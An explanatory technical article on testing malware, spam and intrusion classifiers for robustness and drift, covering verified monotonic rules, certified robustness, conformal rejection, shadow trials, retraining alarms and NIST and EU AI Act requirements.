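Chen and colleagues' classifiers are lists of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions are met. One classifier detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites tend to run many web workers, so the classifier should have the property that more workers never make a site look safer. During training, a solver searches for two inputs that violate this property. In an illustrative run, it finds that a site with one worker gets a higher, more suspicious score than an otherwise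 identical site with three. The training program adjusts the classifier so that this pair no longer violates the property, and the solver searches again. When the solver proves that no violating pair exists, the property holds for all inputs, including ones unlike anything in the training data.

Most earlier work on robustness gave a weaker assurance. It measured the share of test examples whose classification stays the same when the input changes slightly, and that share can fall when the data drift.

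The team also verified four other properties. One limits how far a feature that is easy to change can move the score. Another prevents an attacker from reversing a verdict of at least 98% confidence by changing only one such feature. The table shows the trade-offs of enforcing some of these properties in a detector of Twitter spam accounts.

| Classifier | Spam accounts caught | False-positive rate |
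|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no property required | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost with its own monotonicity option | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Rules with monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Rules with limits on cheap features | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Rules with all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Enforcing all five properties together lowered recall by 5.4 points. A developer who needs only monotonicity would do better with XGBoost's built-in option, which also passed the solver's check. Training the rules took a median of 29 hours on this dataset, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost.

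The performance loss was greater for cryptojacking. A classifier with four properties still caught every malicious site in the test, but its false-positive rate was 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for XGBoost. If 1% of 10,000 sites were malicious, that would mean about 317 false alarms instead of 30. Chen and colleagues split all three of their datasets at random, so the performance loss on later data is unknown. None of the three datasets contains malware files.

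### Why a proof does not cover new attacks

Each of the five properties compares the scores of two inputs and does not depend on whether either input is classified correctly, so a classifier that labels every input benign satisfies all of them.

If Drebin's negative weights were set to zero and its positive weights stayed the same, adding harmless strings would no longer help the makers of FakeInstaller. But the score would still fall to 1.07 if they stopped using text messages, as in the earlier example. With a monotonic classifier, attackers can lower the score only by removing or replacing whatever raises it. That can take a lot of work, but malware authors do it anyway when they change how they make money.

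A proof about features also has to hold for the programs themselves. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that a monotonic classifier gives a guarantee only if the features are monotonic too, meaning that the changes an attacker can easily make never lower them. Histograms typically fail this condition. For example, if a certain byte makes up 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, an attacker can lower its share from 10% to 5% by appending 1,000 other bytes. The paper also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one with suitably altered features, so the difficulty is finding those features.

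Randomized smoothing gives another kind of guarantee. The developer adds random noise to an input's features many times and derives a lower bound on the classifier's confidence and a distance within which the verdict will not change. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies this to Windows malware. Its guarantee applies to one file at a time and covers only changes within that distance. The paper leaves evolving attack strategies to future work.

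New attacks usually differ from known ones by much more than a small change in features. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks with slightly altered features. When Zaro left each family of attacks out of training in turn, average detection of the missing family was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. Zaro measured robustness rather than proving it, but the results show that resistance to small changes is a poor guide to detection of unfamiliar attacks.

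### Rejection through conformal evaluation

If a classifier will meet attacks it can't recognize, it helps if it can decline to judge them. Barbero and colleagues base their rejection method, Transcendent, on a p-value that compares each new sample with calibration samples, which are labelled examples kept out of training. They first need a nonconformity score α, which is higher the worse a sample fits its predicted class. If S is the set of scores of the calibration samples in that class, and α* is the new sample's score, then

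p = (number of scores in S that are at least α*) / (number of scores in S)

For a linear detector, the nonconformity score can be the negative distance from the decision boundary, so samples close to the boundary fit worst. Suppose five malicious calibration apps lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0, and the detector flags three new apps.

| New app's distance | Calibration apps at least as close to the boundary | p-value | Verdict with a threshold of 0.3 |
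|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Rejected |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Accepted |
| 5.0 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Accepted |

The app in the last row lies far beyond all the calibration apps, which may mean that it is very unusual, but this score gives it the highest possible p-value. Other scores, such as the distance from the centre of the class, avoid this weakness. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) instead uses the uncertainty of several neural networks together, and tests this on packed programs, for which a classifier trained on EMBER had an F1 of only 0.72.

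The method sets a separate threshold for each class. Barbero and colleagues tried random pairs of thresholds on the calibration data and kept the one that gave the highest F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps. They then ran Drebin on four years of later Android apps without retraining it. The table gives AUT for F1. In the version with ten splits, ten models each have their own calibration data and vote on whether to accept a verdict.

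| Basis for rejection | All apps | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-values, one split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| p-values, ten splits | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Detector's probabilities, one split | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Detector's probabilities, ten splits | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

P-values were clearly better than the detector's own probabilities at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. The rejected apps had an F1 of zero, which means that none of them was malware the detector had correctly flagged. Barbero and colleagues conclude that every rejected verdict would have been wrong, but F1 can't show this because it ignores goodware that the detector correctly passed.

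A rough count suggests that many of the rejected verdicts were correct. The method rejected an average of 26 apps a day, or about 38,600 over the four years. In Kan and colleagues' study, Drebin made about 16,500 errors on nearly the same apps. If it made a similar number here, more than half of the rejections discarded a correct verdict.

About 19% of the apps were rejected, because the rejection rate rose above the 15% limit as the data drifted. At that rate, a store that receives 10,000 apps a day would have to review 1,900 of them, far more than an average company can. Operators can choose thresholds that reject fewer apps. When Barbero and colleagues minimized rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or higher on the calibration data, the rejection rate stayed below 10%, but F1 on the accepted apps declined over time.

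Conformal prediction, the theory behind the method, produces a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to miss the right one no more often than a chosen rate. The guarantee assumes that old and new samples are interchangeable and that every new sample belongs to a known class, and drift can break both assumptions. Barbero and colleagues therefore treat a low p-value as a sign that the assumptions have failed, but the error rate on accepted samples has no guaranteed limit.

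### Does confidence stay reliable under drift?

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* introduces AURORA, a framework for testing whether a detector is least certain where it is most often wrong. Its main experiment covers ten Android malware detectors and 16 ways of measuring their uncertainty. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated every month with 400 new labels, and tested over the period from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, the rejection threshold was set to a value that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The table shows some of the results.

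| Detector and measure of uncertainty | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Share of errors among the 400 least certain apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, own confidence | 0.385 | 0.311 | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin, p-values from five splits | 0.384 | 0.454 | 26.7% |
| HCC, own confidence | 0.391 | 0.258 | 27.4% |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 0.391 | 0.432 | 17.2% |
| CADE, distance from class centres | 0.383 | 0.425 | 18.0% |
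| DRMD, own confidence | 0.435 | 0.436 | 30.6% |

Choosing 400 apps at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors. Every measure caught more than that. *DRMD*, which trains a detector to treat rejection as a third possible answer with its own penalty, caught the most, at 30.6%.

Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 measures, even though all of them detected errors better than chance. An invented example with 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, shows how this can happen.

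| | Malware flagged | Malware missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apps | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| After rejecting 100 apps on both sides of the boundary | 20 | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| After rejecting 100 apps that the detector passed | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.57 |

Both policies remove 20 errors. Rejecting apps on both sides of the boundary also removes 20 correct detections, which lowers F1, while rejecting only passed apps can't remove any. But rejected detections aren't lost if someone examines them. If analysts label every rejected app correctly, the first policy finds 50 malicious apps in total and the second finds 60, both more than the original 40. F1 on accepted apps is therefore the right measure when rejected apps go unexamined for a long time, but it understates performance when analysts can keep up.

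In AURORA's comparison, rejection raised F1 by 6 to 7 points for all four versions of Transcendent. The best F1 on accepted apps was still only 0.454, far below the 0.95 in Barbero and colleagues' own test. AURORA used newer apps and also set thresholds without labels, so these results can't show which change accounts for more of the gap.

Confidence also became less reliable over time. For 13 of the 16 measures, the chance that a wrong verdict was less certain than a right one tended to fall. For HCC's comparison with similar training apps, this chance fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than guessing. CADE's most confident verdicts, those for the 1% of apps closest to a class centre, were wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical rate for all apps. An attacker who imitates ordinary software would produce this pattern, but so would malware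 whose features happen to look ordinary.

The rejection workload also drifted. The target was to reject 11.7% of incoming apps, but the actual averages ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. An operator who plans to rely on rejection should test it on later data, just as they would test the detector, and count the rejected cases for each month. The results may look much better on an easier dataset, such as API Graph, where F1 hardly declined.

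### Trial runs without enforcement

An operator can learn things from a trial run on live data that can't be learned from archived data. The operator sends a copy of incoming files, traffic or prompts to the new classifier and records its verdicts, while the existing system still decides what to block. Many security products have a mode for this, such as "DetectionOnly" in ModSecurity, an open-source firewall for websites.

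Even without labels, the operator learns how many alarms the classifier raises per day, how long it takes, and how often it rejects an input. If analysts then check the alarms, the operator also learns the classifier's precision at the site's real ratio of attacks to harmless activity, a ratio that evaluators otherwise have to guess. Vela and Pellicer ran a small trial of this kind on their own computer.

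Recall is much harder to measure. If 1% of a million files are malicious, a detector with Drebin's error rates misses 600 malicious files and passes 980,100 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,600 passed files is malware. Analysts who reviewed 80 random passed files a day would need roughly 200 days to find ten misses. The operator can find some misses faster by rescanning passed files a month later, when antivirus products have caught up, by examining files on which the old and new systems disagree, or by planting known attacks. Each method finds only certain kinds of miss, so none gives an unbiased estimate of recall.

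Confirming a low false-positive rate takes many harmless files. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n independent harmless files, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 files with no false alarms. Versions of the same program are not independent, so ten of them count as fewer than ten files.

The copy should come from a point before the existing filter. Otherwise the new classifier receives only the attacks that the old one missed, and its results will be a misleading guide to how it will perform once it takes over.

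A silent trial can't show how attackers will respond, because the new classifier blocks nothing and gives them no reason to change. Operators can learn more by first enforcing its verdicts on a small share of traffic. A trial of a few weeks is also weak evidence of how the classifier will perform over the following year.

### Alarms that trigger retraining

The evidence from any test goes out of date, so an operator needs to know when to repeat the test. Because labels arrive late, many drift alarms compare only the features of old and new samples.

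Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested such alarms in August 2026. Their preferred one uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that contains most of a set of samples without needing labels. They apply it to successive batches of 50 and calculate

r = number of samples outside the region / number inside

If 5 of the first 50 samples lie outside, r is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 do, r is 15/35, or 0.43. The change of 0.32 would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.2, and the program would retrain both the classifier and the alarm on the new batch.

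They compared this with two alarms, one based on how clearly the samples form clusters and the other on a statistical test of whether two batches have the same distribution. The table gives typical results for a neural network.

| When the classifier is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | All |
| After a statistical test alarm | 0.938 | 69% |
| After a clustering alarm | 0.948 | 58% |
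| After a one-class alarm | 0.949 | 65% |
| After every batch | 0.967 | None |

The one-class alarm kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with about a third of the work. But the experiment involved telling two Android malware families apart and included no goodware. The alarm monitored samples already known to belong to one family, which a real operator would have to identify first. Each model was also trained on only 60 apps at a time, so the one that was never retrained was poorly trained from the start.

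The team tuned the classifiers on the test samples because the batches were too small for separate validation data, and it describes the results as an upper bound. It also chose the alarm settings after measuring their effect on accuracy. The alarm works without labels, but retraining requires them, and the experiment supplied correct ones as soon as an alarm went off.

Even a well-tuned alarm of this type can miss a change in P(Y|X), such as the one caused by malware that resembles flashlight apps, if the features involved remain about as common as before. It can also go off when harmless software changes in ways that cause no errors.

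Barbero and colleagues suggest using a rising rejection rate as another signal to retrain. This works only if the thresholds stay fixed, because resetting them every month to match recent scores removes much of the rise. In the AURORA test, where thresholds were reset monthly, 13 of the 16 measures led to fewer rejected apps than planned on average, while every detector's F1 declined. It is therefore safer to also schedule the next full test, and to bring it forward if there is an alarm.

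### What official texts ask for

Neither of the two best-known official texts on AI risk sets a minimum recall for security classifiers or prescribes a particular test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of them, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. Under Measure 2.5, an organization should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits on how well it generalizes beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Under other items, the organization should monitor the system in use and ensure that it fails safely outside its limits, which rejection can help to achieve.

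The framework does not specify how detailed the record should be, but operators need specifics rather than a warning that "performance may vary." For an Android detector, the entry might state that its training apps came from Google Play up to June 2026, that its recall was 20 points lower on apps from other markets, and that nobody has tested it on apps that load code after installation.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main accuracy duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. They must also take suitable measures against attacks, such as those that manipulate training data or use inputs designed to cause errors. The Act originally set 2 August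 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III, so suppliers need to check the amended text for the date in force.

Most malware and intrusion detectors probably fall outside these duties. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals do not themselves create duties or exemptions.

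A security tool's purpose can still bring it under the Act. Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which could include software that looks for insider threats. The supplier of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, may rely on a filter for malicious prompts to meet Article 15 and would then need evidence that the filter works.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers antivirus software and intrusion detection systems by name, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. It addresses weaknesses in the product, such as unpatched flaws, and does not require a minimum detection rate. A buyer who wants proof that a classifier generalizes will usually have to require it in the contract, for example by asking for monthly results on data the supplier has never had.
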